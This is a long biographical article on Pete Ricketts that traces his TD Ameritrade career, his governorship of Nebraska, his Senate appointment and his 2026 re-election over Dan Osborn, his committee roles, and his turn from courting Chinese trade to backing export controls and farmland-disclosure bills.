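# Pete Ricketts: from Nebraska governor to US senator and critic of China

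## How did Pete Ricketts get from the family brokerage to the governor's office, and what did he do there?

Pete Ricketts, born in Nebraska City in 1964, is a Republican US senator who governed Nebraska from 2015 to 2023. Before becoming governor, he helped run the brokerage his father built, later called TD Ameritrade. He has served in the Senate since January 2023 and has pressed to keep the advanced chips used to train and run AI models out of China. In November 2026 he won re-election over the independent Dan Osborn, as Hubbard reported in *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects* (2026).

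### The family firm

His father, Joe Ricketts, went into business for himself just as brokers became free to set their own commissions. For almost two hundred years, stock exchange rules had fixed the commissions that brokers charged the public, so no firm could win customers by charging less. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, ended fixed rates from 1 May 1975 despite hard lobbying by the industry, according to the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*. This made room for discount brokers, which carry out customers' orders for a low fee without the advice and research that older firms included in their price.

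First Omaha Securities was one of the earliest discount brokerages. Joe Ricketts (2019) recalls in his memoir that he borrowed much of his $12,500 share from a partner, a brother and friends. The memoir and the Museum of American Finance's *Joe Ricketts* say he co-founded the firm, but the company history *Ameritrade Holding Corp* says he and his partners joined a small investment bank dating from 1971. Either way, the discount business began in 1975, and he had majority control by 1981.

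The firm grew by finding cheaper ways to take orders, first by touch-tone telephone and then over the internet. The parent company took the name Ameritrade in November 1996, sold shares to the public in March 1997 and began offering internet trades at $8 each that October. In January 2006, TD Ameritrade (2006) announced that it had been formed through Ameritrade's purchase of a rival, TD Waterhouse.

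Pete Ricketts joined the family brokerage in 1993. He had a biology degree and an MBA from the University of Chicago, and had worked for a year at the Union Pacific railroad and in sales for an environmental consultancy. He spent his first few months at the firm answering customers' calls. Ameritrade's *Proxy Statement Pursuant to Section 14(a)*, a notice to shareholders from January 2002, lists his later posts: president of the subsidiary Accutrade; senior vice-president for marketing, for product development and for strategy, the last of which included international expansion; and, from June 2001, president of the division that served individual investors. As head of marketing he led a $200 million advertising campaign, which the company called successful. Ameritrade had planned to spend about that sum on advertising in fiscal 2000. Revenue more than doubled that year, to $654.4 million,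 but heavy marketing costs left the firm with a net loss of $13.6 million.

Pete Ricketts's surname plainly helped him at Ameritrade. His parents, through two trusts, controlled every share of the smaller of the company's two classes of stock. Holders of that class elected five of the nine directors, and Ricketts was one of the five. His father, Joe Ricketts, gave up the chief executive's job in February 2001, and the company hired an outsider, Joe Moglia of Merrill Lynch, to replace him. Pete Ricketts reached his highest post under Moglia. The 2002 notice lists no chief operating officer, but by June 2005, when TD Bank Financial Group (2005) presented the coming merger to investors, he was president and chief operating officer, and his father was still chairman. Pete Ricketts put his net worth in 2006 at between $45 million and $50 million. It has grown a good deal since, enough for opponents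 to make an issue of it in 2026.

### A $12 million defeat

Ricketts dates his interest in politics to 2004, when he joined the board of a group that defeated an attempt to expand gambling in Nebraska. State officials and Republicans in Washington then recruited him to run for the US Senate in 2006. Both details come from Governing's *Wealthy Governor, Billionaire Family Changed Nebraska Elections*, an analysis that the Flatwater Free Press, a Nebraska news outlet, first published during the 2024 campaign.

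The seat looked winnable for Republicans. George W. Bush had taken 65 percent of the state's vote in 2004, and the Democratic incumbent, Ben Nelson, had won with only 51 percent in 2000. But Bush had made the obvious Republican candidate, Governor Mike Johanns, his agriculture secretary. According to a forecast from the University of Virginia's Center for Politics, Ricketts excited Republicans because he would spend his own money.

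Ricketts won the May 2006 Senate primary with 48 percent of the vote after putting in $4.7 million of his own money, according to KLKN-TV's *Vote 2006* (2006). The FEC's *Top 50 2006 Senate Campaigns by Contributions and Loans from the Candidate* shows that by the end of June his contributions and loans had reached $6,425,597, more than any other Senate candidate in the country had given their own campaign. His total for the race is usually given as about $11.3 million, but that was the count in October. Legilist, a website that compiles campaign filings, lists $12,025,597 by the end of the year, nearly 90 percent of everything the campaign took in. His spending also helped his opponent a little, because a federal rule known as the Millionaire's Amendment let Nelson accept larger donations. Nelson won by 378,388 votes to 213,928, or 64 percent to 36.

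It was a bad year for Republicans, which explains some of that margin but hardly all. A panel of political and media experts quoted in the McCook Gazette's *Why negative ads didn't pay off for Ricketts* blamed his advertising. About half of his 55 television spots attacked Nelson, though that count came from Nelson's side and should be treated with some caution. For many Nebraskans, these ads were the first they had heard of Ricketts. The panel's explanation is consistent with what he changed in his next campaign. He spent less of his own money, raised more from others, travelled the state more, and had a strategist from the start in Jessica Flanagain, a former executive director of the state party.

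In between, he returned to TD Ameritrade's board and gained the political standing he had lacked. In 2007 he co-founded the Platte Institute for Economic Research, a Nebraska policy group that he called a "free market think tank" and the state's newspapers called conservative. He was its president until 2013. From 2007 to 2012 he also represented Nebraska on the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body. From 2007 to 2013 he was a trustee of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington on whose board his father had also sat. None of these posts required him to win a public vote, but they gave him six years of contacts in state policy and national party circles.

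Term limits kept Governor Dave Heineman out of the 2014 race, and two strong Republican contenders had dropped out by early 2013. Ricketts entered in September 2013. The state attorney general, Jon Bruning, joined in February 2014 and was immediately seen as the favourite. Ricketts won the six-way Republican primary with 26.5 percent of the vote, beating Bruning by 2,175 votes (57,936 to 55,761).

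The general election was easier. His Democratic opponent, Chuck Hassebrook, a former regent of the state university, favoured expanding Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and raising the minimum wage. Ricketts opposed both and promised tax cuts, which Hassebrook said would mostly benefit the rich and starve public services. By the last reports before the vote, Ricketts's campaign had spent about $6 million, including $930,000 he had lent it, and Hassebrook's slightly more than $2.5 million. Ricketts won 57 percent to 39. Four years later he beat the Democrat Bob Krist 59 percent to 41.

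### The governor and the Unicameral

Nebraska is the only state with a single-chamber legislature. The Unicameral, as Nebraskans call it, has 49 members, who run without party labels. Overriding a governor's veto takes three-fifths of the members, or 30 votes. Most members are registered Republicans, but in Ricketts's first session many of them did not vote as he, a Republican governor, wanted.

In 2015 the legislature overrode his vetoes of three major bills. One raised the petrol tax to pay for roads and bridges. Another allowed driving licences for immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children and whom the Obama administration had shielded from deportation. The third abolished the death penalty.

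Ricketts did not take the first two defeats to the voters, but he helped take the death penalty repeal to them. Nebraska law lets citizens challenge a new statute by petition. If enough of them sign, the statute is suspended until the public votes on it. Supporters of capital punishment began collecting signatures soon after the override, and Ricketts gave their campaign $200,000. They gathered enough to suspend the repeal before it took effect.

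Opponents challenged the petition in court. State law requires a petition's organisers to file a sworn list of its sponsors, and Ricketts was not on it. The plaintiffs argued that he should have been, because he was "the primary initiating force" behind the drive, and that the omission made the petition invalid. A district judge in Lancaster County dismissed the case in early 2016, reasoning that giving money to a petition does not by itself make someone a sponsor. The Nebraska Supreme Court upheld the dismissal that July, in *Hargesheimer v. Gale*.

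The ruling established only that the petition was lawful. No court had reason to decide whether a governor who has lost an override should use a private fortune to reverse it, because that is a question of political propriety. In November 2016, 61.2 percent of voters chose to keep the death penalty. Money got the measure on the ballot, but it is hard to attribute a margin of more than 20 points to $200,000, and Ricketts was closer to Nebraskans on this issue than their legislature was. In 2018 the state executed Carey Dean Moore, its first execution in 21 years. Ricketts, a Catholic, rebuffed the Church's appeals to stop.

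In 2016 Ricketts also supported conservative challengers who unseated three Republican incumbents, all of whom had opposed him on some or all of the three overrides. At that year's state party convention he denounced legislators who had departed from party positions and called for more "platform Republicans". Thirteen legislators, five of them registered Republicans, responded with a joint statement accusing him of putting partisanship above principle. One of the signers, Laura Ebke, left the party for the Libertarians shortly afterwards, citing the speech as one reason. The legislature had overridden him again that spring, 31 votes to 13, on a bill to let the same group of young immigrants hold professional licences. But he did stop a plan for an independent commission to draw electoral maps, which he called an "unelected and unaccountable board", and its sponsor did not seek an override.

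It is unclear how much the family's money changed the way legislators voted. Governing reported that the family spent at least $9.8 million on Nebraska campaigns and causes over the decade in which Ricketts ran for governor and served, compared with no more than $400,000 in any earlier election cycle. At most 12 percent of the giving by Ricketts and his parents went to his own campaigns. Bob Kerrey, a Democrat who had also been Nebraska's governor and a US senator, said a wavering legislator would think, "If I vote against it, he's going to fund my opponent". Legislators interviewed by the reporters denied that the money had affected them, though they would have had reason to deny it.

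The case of Matt Williams at least shows that the threat was real. Williams, a Republican banker, entered the Unicameral the year Ricketts became governor, with a $1,000 donation from him. He then voted to override Ricketts's veto on the death penalty. Seven years later, when Williams ran for the state university's board of regents, Ricketts gave his opponent, Kathy Wilmot, $20,000 and was the main funder of two political committees that spent $160,000 supporting her and attacking him. Williams lost. He had raised $455,000 himself, but Heineman, who had endorsed Wilmot, said the outside money had contributed to the result.

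Ricketts and Flanagain give a simpler explanation. They say they support the most conservative candidate who can win a race. That fairly describes most political giving, and the donations were legal because Nebraska sets no limit on what an American citizen may contribute. But Ricketts differed from other donors because he was also the governor, and those legislators would be voting on his vetoes. Heineman, who was no enemy of his, made the same point.

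### Taxes, trade and COVID-19

Cutting taxes, especially property tax, was Ricketts's main aim as governor. He mentioned property tax twice in his brief second inaugural address, according to the Unicameral Update's *Gov. Ricketts takes oath of office*. His Senate office's *About Pete* credits him with more than $12.7 billion in tax relief, over $10 billion of it on property, and with ending state tax on veterans' retirement income and Social Security benefits. The total runs to 2027, four years after he left the governorship, so it includes relief that later governors and legislatures had to keep in place. His office also says he held the growth of state budgets to an average of 2.8 percent a year. These are substantial changes for a state of about two million people, but they don't resolve Hassebrook's earlier objection about who would gain from the tax cuts and which services would lose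 funding because of them.

He also promoted exports through trade missions, which are official trips abroad by state leaders and businesses to win sales and investment. These missions took him to China, though he later banned the Chinese app TikTok from state devices.

During the pandemic he opposed mask and vaccine mandates at every level of government. In June 2020 he threatened to withhold a share of $100 million in federal relief from local governments that required masks in courthouses and other public offices, although health authorities were recommending masks. In October 2021 he ordered state agencies not to comply with the federal government's vaccine requirements for employees. These actions reflected a dislike of the mandates themselves rather than a consistent view of local control, since in 2020 he was trying to overrule local governments.

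In 2022, late in Ricketts's time as governor, the state's Board of Pardons pardoned a man convicted of a violent sexual assault. Ricketts chaired the board and supported the pardon. Nobody had told the victim about the hearing or given her a chance to testify. An attack advertisement in the 2026 Senate campaign used the pardon against him.

By then he had also lost some of his hold on the Nebraska Republican Party. He and his parents supplied 45 percent of the $1.2 million that its state committee raised in the 2022 cycle, but a faction hostile to him still threw out the party's leaders at that year's convention. "Pete brought this on himself," one member of the faction, Matt Innis, told a reporter. The family stopped giving, and the party lost most of its income. Ricketts's second term ended on 5 January 2023, according to the National Governors Association's *Gov. Pete Ricketts*.

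## How did he reach the Senate and keep the seat, and what powers do his posts give him?

Ricketts's term as governor ended on 5 January 2023, and he returned to public office eighteen days later. On 8 January, Ben Sasse, a Republican two years into his second Senate term, resigned to become president of the University of Florida. Nebraska's governor appoints someone to a vacant Senate seat until the next general election, and Jim Pillen, a fellow Republican, had succeeded Ricketts as governor three days before the resignation. Pillen announced on 12 January that he had chosen Ricketts, who took the oath on 23 January, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Senator Pete Ricketts (R-NE)*.

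Pillen's appointment of Ricketts to the Senate was open to an obvious objection, because Ricketts had helped fund Pillen's 2022 campaign. Pillen denied that the money had influenced his choice. He had received 111 applications and interviewed nine people. The applicants included Brett Lindstrom, who had run for governor in 2022, and Ann Ashford, a Democrat.

Ricketts was a strong candidate. He had won two statewide elections by 18 points each, and he committed to running in both 2024 and 2026, so the party would not have to defend an open seat. That makes Pillen's denial believable. But Pillen still had a conflict of interest, despite the many applicants, because he alone made the choice and Ricketts had helped to elect him.

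### Two elections in two years

Ricketts first faced voters for the seat in November 2024. He beat the Democrat Preston Love Jr., a professor who had managed Jesse Jackson's 1984 presidential campaign, by 62.6 percent to 37.4, according to Ballotpedia (2026). He did better than the other Republicans in contested statewide races that year, but the race was not much of a test because Love had far less money. By the end of June, Ricketts had raised $4.3 million and Love $164,288, more than a third of which was Love's own money.

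Sasse had won the seat in 2020 for a six-year term ending in January 2027. A special election fills only the rest of the existing term, so the win gave Ricketts two years, and he had to run again in 2026 for his first full term.

On the same day in 2024, Nebraska's other senator, the Republican Deb Fischer, won by a much smaller margin than Ricketts. She beat Dan Osborn, an independent, by 53.2 percent to 46.5, with no Democrat in the race. Osborn, a former union president who had led a strike at the cereal maker Kellogg's, then began a campaign for Ricketts's seat.

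### The independent and the alleged plants

The state Democratic Party endorsed Osborn in August 2025 and did not want a candidate of its own, who would have split the vote against Ricketts. William Forbes, a pastor who had voted for Donald Trump in several elections, entered the Democratic primary anyway. Jane Kleeb, the party's chair, accused him of trying to "trick voters"; he said he was a lifelong Democrat and denied being a Republican plant.

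The party responded by backing Cindy Burbank, a retired pharmacy technician who told Democrats on her website that Osborn deserved "a fair shot" at Ricketts. Republicans complained that Burbank was not a good-faith candidate, and Nebraska's secretary of state, Bob Evnen, removed her from the ballot on 17 March 2026. Six days later the state Supreme Court put her back because Evnen had missed the deadline for considering complaints. She won the May primary with nearly 90 percent of the vote.

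On 16 July, Nebraska Secretary of State Evnen's office announced in *Secretary of State certifies Dan Osborn's U.S. Senate candidate petition* (2026) that Osborn had enough valid signatures to run. The next day, Burbank asked to leave the ballot. Forbes sued to make the party field a candidate, but a judge dismissed the case in August.

Republicans were right that Burbank did not intend to stay in the race if she could not win. But she had said so before the primary, so she does not seem to have deceived her voters.

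A smaller dispute concerned Mike Marvin, a former union official who won the nomination of the Legal Marijuana NOW party. Republicans predicted that he would drop out and endorse Osborn. Marvin denied it, but Burbank had paid his $1,740 filing fee after the state refused Marvin's check because it was for the wrong amount. In late August Marvin withdrew, citing his health, and endorsed Osborn. He had missed the deadline for removing his name, so it stayed on the ballot. Two new parties, the Nebraska Working People Party and the America First Party, also ran candidates. Democrats thought the first party's name was confusing, and Republicans had the same objection to the second.

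Ricketts called Osborn a "fake" independent. Senate Republicans' main outside group went further, calling him "Democrat Dan Osborn" in an advertisement recorded in Semblen's *Nebraska Senate 2026 ads* (2026). Osborn said he would join neither party's caucus and form an independent one. The charge was partly fair, since Osborn needed Democrats to stand aside to win the seat. It was weaker as a prediction of how he would vote in the Senate, where he had no record.

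### A rich man's race

Osborn campaigned mainly against the influence of money. He promised to seek a ban on corporate PAC donations and on stock trading by members of Congress, and he warned about large investors buying farmland. He also opposed AI data centres, which Ricketts supported. Ricketts's wealth, whatever its exact size, made him a convenient opponent for this campaign. One of Osborn's fundraising advertisements called him "a literal billionaire", although the net worth Ricketts had given for 2006 was far lower.

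Osborn was also well funded. PaidForPolitics' *Nebraska Senate 2026* (2026), a tally of federal filings, counted $70.5 million in outside spending on the general election, or about $92 per vote. Outside groups spent more on Osborn's side than on Ricketts's, but Ricketts's own campaign outspent Osborn's.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Ricketts | Osborn |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own campaign, to 14 October | 13.8 | 9.1 |
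| Outside groups supporting him | 1.2 | 13.4 |
| Outside groups attacking his opponent | 31.4 | 23.9 |
| Total | 46.4 | 46.4 |

The tie is partly due to timing, because the campaigns' figures stop almost three weeks before the vote. Even so, Ricketts did not buy this election, because his opponent had enough financial support to respond. In 2006 Ricketts supplied most of his side's money himself, but in 2026 national groups spent more than twice as much on his behalf as his own campaign did.

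Groups on both sides spent mostly on attacks. Nebraska Values PAC, the largest on Osborn's side, spent $16.7 million, nearly all of it against Ricketts. Defend American Jobs spent $13.5 million against Osborn. In October, the Senate Leadership Fund, the big-donor group allied with Senate Republicans, disclosed that it was the funder of Cornhusker Majority, an entity through which it had already put $7 million into the race. Political Wire's *Republicans Spend Big to Defend Nebraska Senate Seat* (2026) relayed that disclosure from the Wall Street Journal. Until then, Nebraskans could not easily learn that Washington Republicans had paid for Cornhusker Majority's advertisements.

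Ricketts won 382,401 votes (49.8 percent) to Osborn's 338,741 (44.2 percent) in the final count, according to the Nebraska Secretary of State's *Official Results General Election November 3, 2026* (2026). His 5.6-point margin was well above his lead of about two points in the last polling averages. But he finished just short of a majority and won fewer votes than any other Republican running statewide, including Pillen.

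Osborn would still have lost if he had won every vote cast for the minor candidates. Marvin and the Working People candidate, Robin Richards, took 36,782 votes between them, and Ricketts won by 43,660.

Some of Ricketts's trouble came from outside Nebraska. Hubbard pointed to an unpopular war with Iran and high fuel prices, which hurt Republicans generally. That explains a good part of the fall from 62.6 percent, as does a much better-funded opponent. No one knows how much the attacks on his wealth contributed.

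### From junior member to subcommittee chair

Ricketts joined the Foreign Relations Committee in his first weeks in the Senate, though new senators rarely get much choice of committees. He also joined Environment and Public Works and the Special Committee on Aging, according to his office's *Ricketts Announces Senate Committee Assignments* (2023). Because Democrats held the majority, the best subcommittee post open to him was ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. His office's *Ricketts Announces Subcommittee Assignments* (2023) lists him as ranking member of two subcommittees, including the one on Europe, and as an ordinary member of the one on East Asia.

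Ricketts moved up quickly after Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. The Congressional Record (2025) lists him among the Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee, directly after the chair, Jim Risch of Idaho. He also joined the Banking and Budget committees.

| Committee | 2023–24 (118th Congress) | 2025–26 (119th Congress) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Relations | Ranking member on Europe; member on East Asia and on State Department management | Second-ranking Republican; chair on East Asia; member on Europe and on State Department management |
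| Environment and Public Works | Ranking member on clean air, climate and nuclear safety | Chair on fisheries, wildlife and water |
| Aging | Member | None |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | None | Member, including on national security and international trade |
| Budget | None | Member |

Ricketts's most important post for China policy is chair of the Subcommittee on East Asia, the Pacific, and International Cybersecurity Policy (the East Asia subcommittee). Its ranking member is Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware. The subcommittee covers American relations with every country in the region, including aid, crime, weapons proliferation and the promotion of American exports. It also handles cybersecurity and space policy worldwide, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Risch Announce SFRC Subcommittee Assignments*.

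A subcommittee chair's main power is to draw attention to issues. Ricketts can call a hearing on a subject he thinks the Senate is neglecting, invite witnesses and question officials on the record. He can lead delegations to the region, where governments will consider him worth persuading. State Department officials have reason to take his questions seriously, because the full committee also vets the department's nominees.

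He has much less power to make decisions. A subcommittee cannot send a bill to the Senate floor; the full committee has to do that, and its chair largely controls what it takes up. Ricketts cannot issue a subpoena on his own authority or order a department to change its policy.

The full committee's power is also limited, because ambassadors cannot take up their posts until the whole Senate has voted. In July 2025, while chairing one of the committee's hearings, Ricketts praised it for advancing 43 of Trump's nominees at a record pace, then complained that many were still waiting for confirmation. *Ricketts Helps Advance President Trump's Nominees* (2025), from his office, rightly presented the committee's progress as an achievement.

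### Why the chip bills go to Banking

In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, not the East Asia subcommittee. These rules, run mainly by the Commerce Department, govern which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad and to whom. *Ricketts Announces Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* (2025), from Senator Pete Ricketts's office, lists "export promotion and controls" among the Banking Committee's responsibilities.

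This looks odd for a question of national security, but there is some logic to it. Foreign Relations deals with arms sales. Banking deals with trade in commercial products, including those that a foreign army could also use. AI chips are commercial products of this kind, so a bill to restrict their sale to China normally goes to Banking first. (The House does it differently and gives export controls to its Foreign Affairs Committee.)

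Ricketts's seat on the Banking Committee therefore matters more to his chip bills than the better-known subcommittee chair he holds elsewhere. If Banking takes up a bill, he can offer amendments and vote on it. He also sits on its subcommittee for national security and international trade, but he chairs neither the committee nor any of its subcommittees. He has held a hearing on China and AI in the subcommittee he does chair, but he may still have to wait for another senator to schedule a vote on the bill he wants.

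Ricketts will have less control over hearings from January 2027. Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the 2026 elections, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026), and the majority party chairs the committees and subcommittees, so he will lose both of his chairs. He could become ranking member on East Asia, Coons's current role, which would let him keep questioning witnesses but not set the agenda. His posts remain unsettled because the Senate sets its committee lists by resolution at the start of each Congress. Republicans will also have fewer committee seats, and Ricketts has little seniority on Banking, which he joined only in 2025.

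## How did he go from courting Chinese trade to calling China the greatest threat?

Ricketts spent his first years as governor looking for customers and investors in China. In September 2015, eight months into the job, he went to Beijing and asked the Chinese government to lift its ban on American beef, which had been in place since 2003 over fears of mad cow disease. He returned in November 2016 with his directors of agriculture and economic development for a week that included Xi'an, Shanghai and Hong Kong. Announcing the second trip, he said China's growing economy offered "nearly boundless opportunities" for the state's farmers and manufacturers, Farm Progress (2016) reported. His trips continued the state's earlier efforts to build trade with China, where it had opened a trade office in Shanghai in 2013, before he took office.

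### Beef, mowers and a sister state

At Yangling, a farming centre near Xi'an, Ricketts attended the groundbreaking for a demonstration farm that uses irrigation equipment from Nebraska manufacturers. He and the governor of Shaanxi, the surrounding province, made Nebraska and Shaanxi formal sister states. He also courted Jiangsu World Group, a Chinese company that runs Worldlawn Power Equipment in Beatrice, Nebraska. He met its chairman in 2015 and visited the company in Zhenjiang in 2016. Within a year of the first meeting, Jiangsu World had expanded Worldlawn into a plant of about 270,000 square feet. Ricketts put its investment in the state at $25 million.

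China reopened its market to American beef in 2017, and that June Ricketts helped load the first box from Nebraska at an Omaha packing plant. He had raised the subject with Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign, and Trump promised to make it a priority, according to KFAB's *Nebraska Beef On Way To China*. The two national governments settled the terms, so a governor can claim only modest credit.

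Ricketts described all this in an interview with Zhang (2018), published on 13 January in the American edition of China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. He said that Nebraska exported nearly $1.3 billion of goods a year to China and had captured 50.5 percent of American beef sales there. Nebraska's beef sales to China came to only about $8.7 million, less than 1 percent of the state's exports to the country. It sold China far more oilseeds and grain.

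His tone was warm throughout. He spoke of "our friends in China", said he hoped to visit again soon and called any investment, domestic or foreign, good for both sides. He mentioned talking with the Chinese internet companies Tencent and Sina during the annual meeting in Omaha of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

Critics later seized on his praise for the Confucius Institute, a centre for Chinese language and culture that the University of Nebraska-Lincoln ran with China's education ministry. In fairly bland terms, he listed the institute among the results of a relationship with Shaanxi that he called "very beneficial", and said such programmes "foster a shared purpose and understanding". He gave no hint that he saw a security problem.

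### The tariff war

Within three months, Nebraska was caught in a trade war. Trump imposed trade restrictions on China, and China responded with tariffs on 128 American products, including pork. According to the Associated Press's *Ricketts voices concerns about tariffs on Nebraska farmers* (2018), Ricketts spoke to Trump's agriculture and commerce secretaries and then warned against disrupting the state's trade relationships, though he also wanted "a level playing field". On 12 April he went to the White House and urged Trump to open new markets for Nebraska's farm products.

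Ricketts was still pressing for a settlement in May. He told China Daily that the proposed tariffs were "certainly a cause for concern among farmers and ranchers" (Chen, 2018, *Nebraska governor hopeful of end to tariff dispute*). In July the administration offered farmers $12 billion in aid. Ricketts called the money a temporary solution and again asked for quick trade deals, but he also said that farmers and ranchers generally supported the president.

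By May 2019 he supported the tariffs outright. In a national radio interview reproduced in Boise State Public Radio's *How The U.S.-China Trade War Is Impacting Nebraska And Its Major Exports* (2019), the host noted that the state's exports to China had fallen by half in 2018 and asked whether he backed Trump's latest round of tariffs. He first talked about Nebraskans' wish for normal trade. When she asked again, he replied, "Oh, I do, yeah, absolutely".

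This interview partly explains why he changed. He said he backed Trump because China was stealing American intellectual property and because its leader, Xi Jinping, wanted to make China the world's leading power by 2049. But Xi had announced his mid-century ambitions at a Communist Party congress in October 2017, three months before the China Daily interview appeared, and complaints about stolen intellectual property were older still. Ricketts was giving these issues more weight as a Republican president made them the centre of his trade policy. That probably influenced him, although nobody can measure how much.

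Ricketts sided with the president, though he had room to disagree. Ben Sasse, the Republican whose Senate seat Ricketts would later take, had said the trade war was cutting farmers' legs out from under them and dismissed the aid as "gold crutches". But Ricketts was not yet calling China an enemy. In 2019 he still wanted a "mutually beneficial" relationship and hoped the dispute would end as soon as possible.

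### TikTok and the party's centenary

On 12 August 2020 Ricketts banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from the state's electronic devices. In a statement quoted in Fox Business's *TikTok banned on all state electronic devices in Nebraska, Gov. Ricketts says*, he said that China's government had long made "systematic, covert efforts" to get sensitive American data, and that Chinese law required TikTok's owner to hand over its users' data on request. He also warned about other apps with Chinese parent companies and named WeChat. Its owner, Tencent, was one of the companies he had been pleased to meet in Omaha.

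Trump had signed an order against TikTok less than a week earlier, so Ricketts was again following the president. Nebraska Public Media's *Governor Ricketts Announces TikTok Ban on State-Owned Devices* (2020) noted that security experts were still arguing over whether the app posed a real risk. But a government does not need proof of spying to keep an app off its own phones, and the ban was a cheap precaution that cost Nebraska's exporters nothing.

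The Confucius Institute in Lincoln closed the same year. A spokesperson for Ricketts later cited the closure as evidence of his record against China, but the university had attributed it to budget cuts, so it is weak evidence of that record.

In July 2021, as the Chinese Communist Party celebrated its hundredth anniversary, Ricketts declared a "Victims of Communism Remembrance Month" in Nebraska. The declaration was symbolic, but it would have been hard to imagine when he spoke to China Daily three and a half years earlier. By the time he left for Washington, he was known as a China hawk, a politician who treats China mainly as a security threat and favours pressure over accommodation.

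### An adversary, not a competitor

Ricketts put his new view most bluntly at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 26 July 2023. When Jose Fernandez, a senior State Department official, called China a competitor, Ricketts replied, "With all due respect, they're an adversary," in an exchange his office published as *Ricketts Blasts Biden State Dept Official* (2023). As evidence he cited Xi's goal for 2049, which he said "means displacing us". In 2019 Ricketts had used the same goal to argue for a fairer trade deal.

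The hearing also dealt with economic coercion, the use of trade to punish a country for its political choices. Lithuania had deepened its ties with Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China retaliated against Lithuanian trade and pressed other European companies to stop dealing with Lithuanian firms. Ricketts compared this to secondary sanctions, which penalise outsiders for doing business with a target. He conceded that the pressure had limited success, but thought China could easily try it again.

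In May 2023 Ricketts co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to end lending to China by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and similar institutions. In June 2025 he announced four bills of his own to stop sanctioned companies and China's military industry from raising money on American markets, as he wrote in *Combatting Communist China* (2025).

He leads the PORCUPINE Act, which would make it easier for Taiwan to buy American weapons and supplies and get them faster. The name alludes to the idea of arming Taiwan so heavily that China would lose too much by invading. He has also co-sponsored the COUNTER Act, aimed at new Chinese military bases around the world. Both were still proposals when he described them in his June 2025 column *Red Alert*.

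The column followed three trips to Asia in three months. In March 2025 he met Japanese leaders in Tokyo. In April he led a delegation to Taiwan and the Philippines with Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on his East Asia subcommittee, and Ted Budd, a Republican. At the end of May he went to Singapore with the Democrat Tammy Duckworth for the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence officials. Travelling with Democrats helps him because his Taiwan policy will need their votes.

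He kept promoting Nebraska's crops on these trips. After the April visit, he reported that Taiwan's vice-president, Hsiao Bi-khim, was interested in buying more American soybeans in place of Brazilian ones. In the same remarks, published in his office's *Ricketts Spends State Work Period Fighting for Nebraska Priorities* (2025), he called China "our greatest external threat" and the national debt the greatest domestic one. By June he had dropped the word "external" and was calling China "the greatest threat to our very way of life".

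### Farmland near the bases

Ricketts has tied the threat most closely to Nebraska through farmland. In spring 2026 federal authorities charged a Chinese national with illegally photographing Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha. In *Stop Communist Spying, Deter Chinese Aggression* (2026), Ricketts used the case to promote two land bills. He wrote that China owned more than 277,000 acres of American farmland as of 2023. That is about 0.03 percent of the country's total. He argued that location matters more than acreage, and pointed to purchases near Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota.

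Foreign buyers of farmland must already report their purchases to the US Department of Agriculture. Ricketts's PLOT Act would lower the reporting threshold to cover smaller foreign stakes and make buyers supply detailed digital maps that local governments and the public could see. His AFIDA Improvements Act, named after the 1978 law that created the reporting system, would set up an online portal and have agencies share more information.

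These bills are sensible if officials really do not know who owns land beside a runway. Ricketts presents them as part of an effort to "restrict" ownership by foreign adversaries, but as he describes them, neither would stop a Chinese company from buying a field or have prevented a man from taking photographs at Offutt.

By May 2026 the House Agriculture Committee had put the AFIDA provisions in its farm bill, but the committee's text is still far from becoming law. Any of his bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, including those on AI chips and the machines that make them. He would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

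### The cement holding

Ricketts has faced charges of inconsistency since he entered the Senate, first over his investments. In January 2023 The Daily Beast's *New Nebraska Senator Pete Ricketts China Investments Causing Concern* reported that he had been a limited partner (an investor with no part in running the business) in a Beijing-based private equity fund headed by Gabriel Schulze. Two Schulze entities in which Ricketts had declared stakes had signed a $23 million deal in 2021 to "hand over control" of an Ethiopian cement plant to Chinese interests. They signed it in the same month as his tribute to the victims of communism.

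West China Cement's stock exchange notice, *Discloseable Transaction* (2021), confirms the date and price. On 16 July 2021, the company agreed to pay two Schulze funds about $23.4 million for their shares in National Cement, the plant's owner. The funds could not transfer control because they held only roughly 14 percent of National Cement. West China Cement planned to gain control by buying up to $170 million of newly issued shares under a separate agreement that September. The Schulze sale was one of the conditions for that agreement, but it was a small part of the takeover.

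The Daily Beast later reported that Ricketts had received between $2,501 and $5,000 from the sale in the previous year, according to Raw Story's *China-hawk GOP senator making thousands of dollars from business deal*. His office replied that he had played no part in the decision to sell. It described the money as a "holdback", part of the price that the buyer pays later, and expected one more payment of between $1,001 and $15,000, which would bring the total to at most $20,000.

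Raw Story also called the buyer a company controlled by the Chinese government, which is an overstatement. According to West China Cement's *Annual Report 2021*, its largest shareholder was its chairman, Zhang Jimin, with 32.3 percent. A subsidiary of Anhui Conch Cement held another 27.1 percent, and two of the eight directors worked for Conch. The provincial government of Anhui indirectly controlled Conch, according to CemNet's *Conch Group unveils restructuring plan*. The Daily Beast's first description, "state-backed", was fair because the state had a large minority interest in the buyer.

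Ricketts's *Annual Report for Calendar 2024* (2025), filed with the Senate, no longer listed National Cement among his assets. It still listed between $250,001 and $500,000 in Schulze's Ethiopian fund, which paid him no income in 2024, and a remaining stake of no more than $15,000 in a Beijing fund that he understood had been winding down since 2018.

In the first Daily Beast article, Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, said he did not think Ricketts had broken any rule but expected a conflict of interest once the Senate took up bills on investment in China. Ricketts has since written such bills. He and his wife reported at least $1.8 million in emerging-markets funds, which normally hold some Chinese shares. If anything, his bills could restrict investments like his own. The cement story is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because it shows that Ricketts, a rich man with many different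 investments, had not checked them against his speeches.

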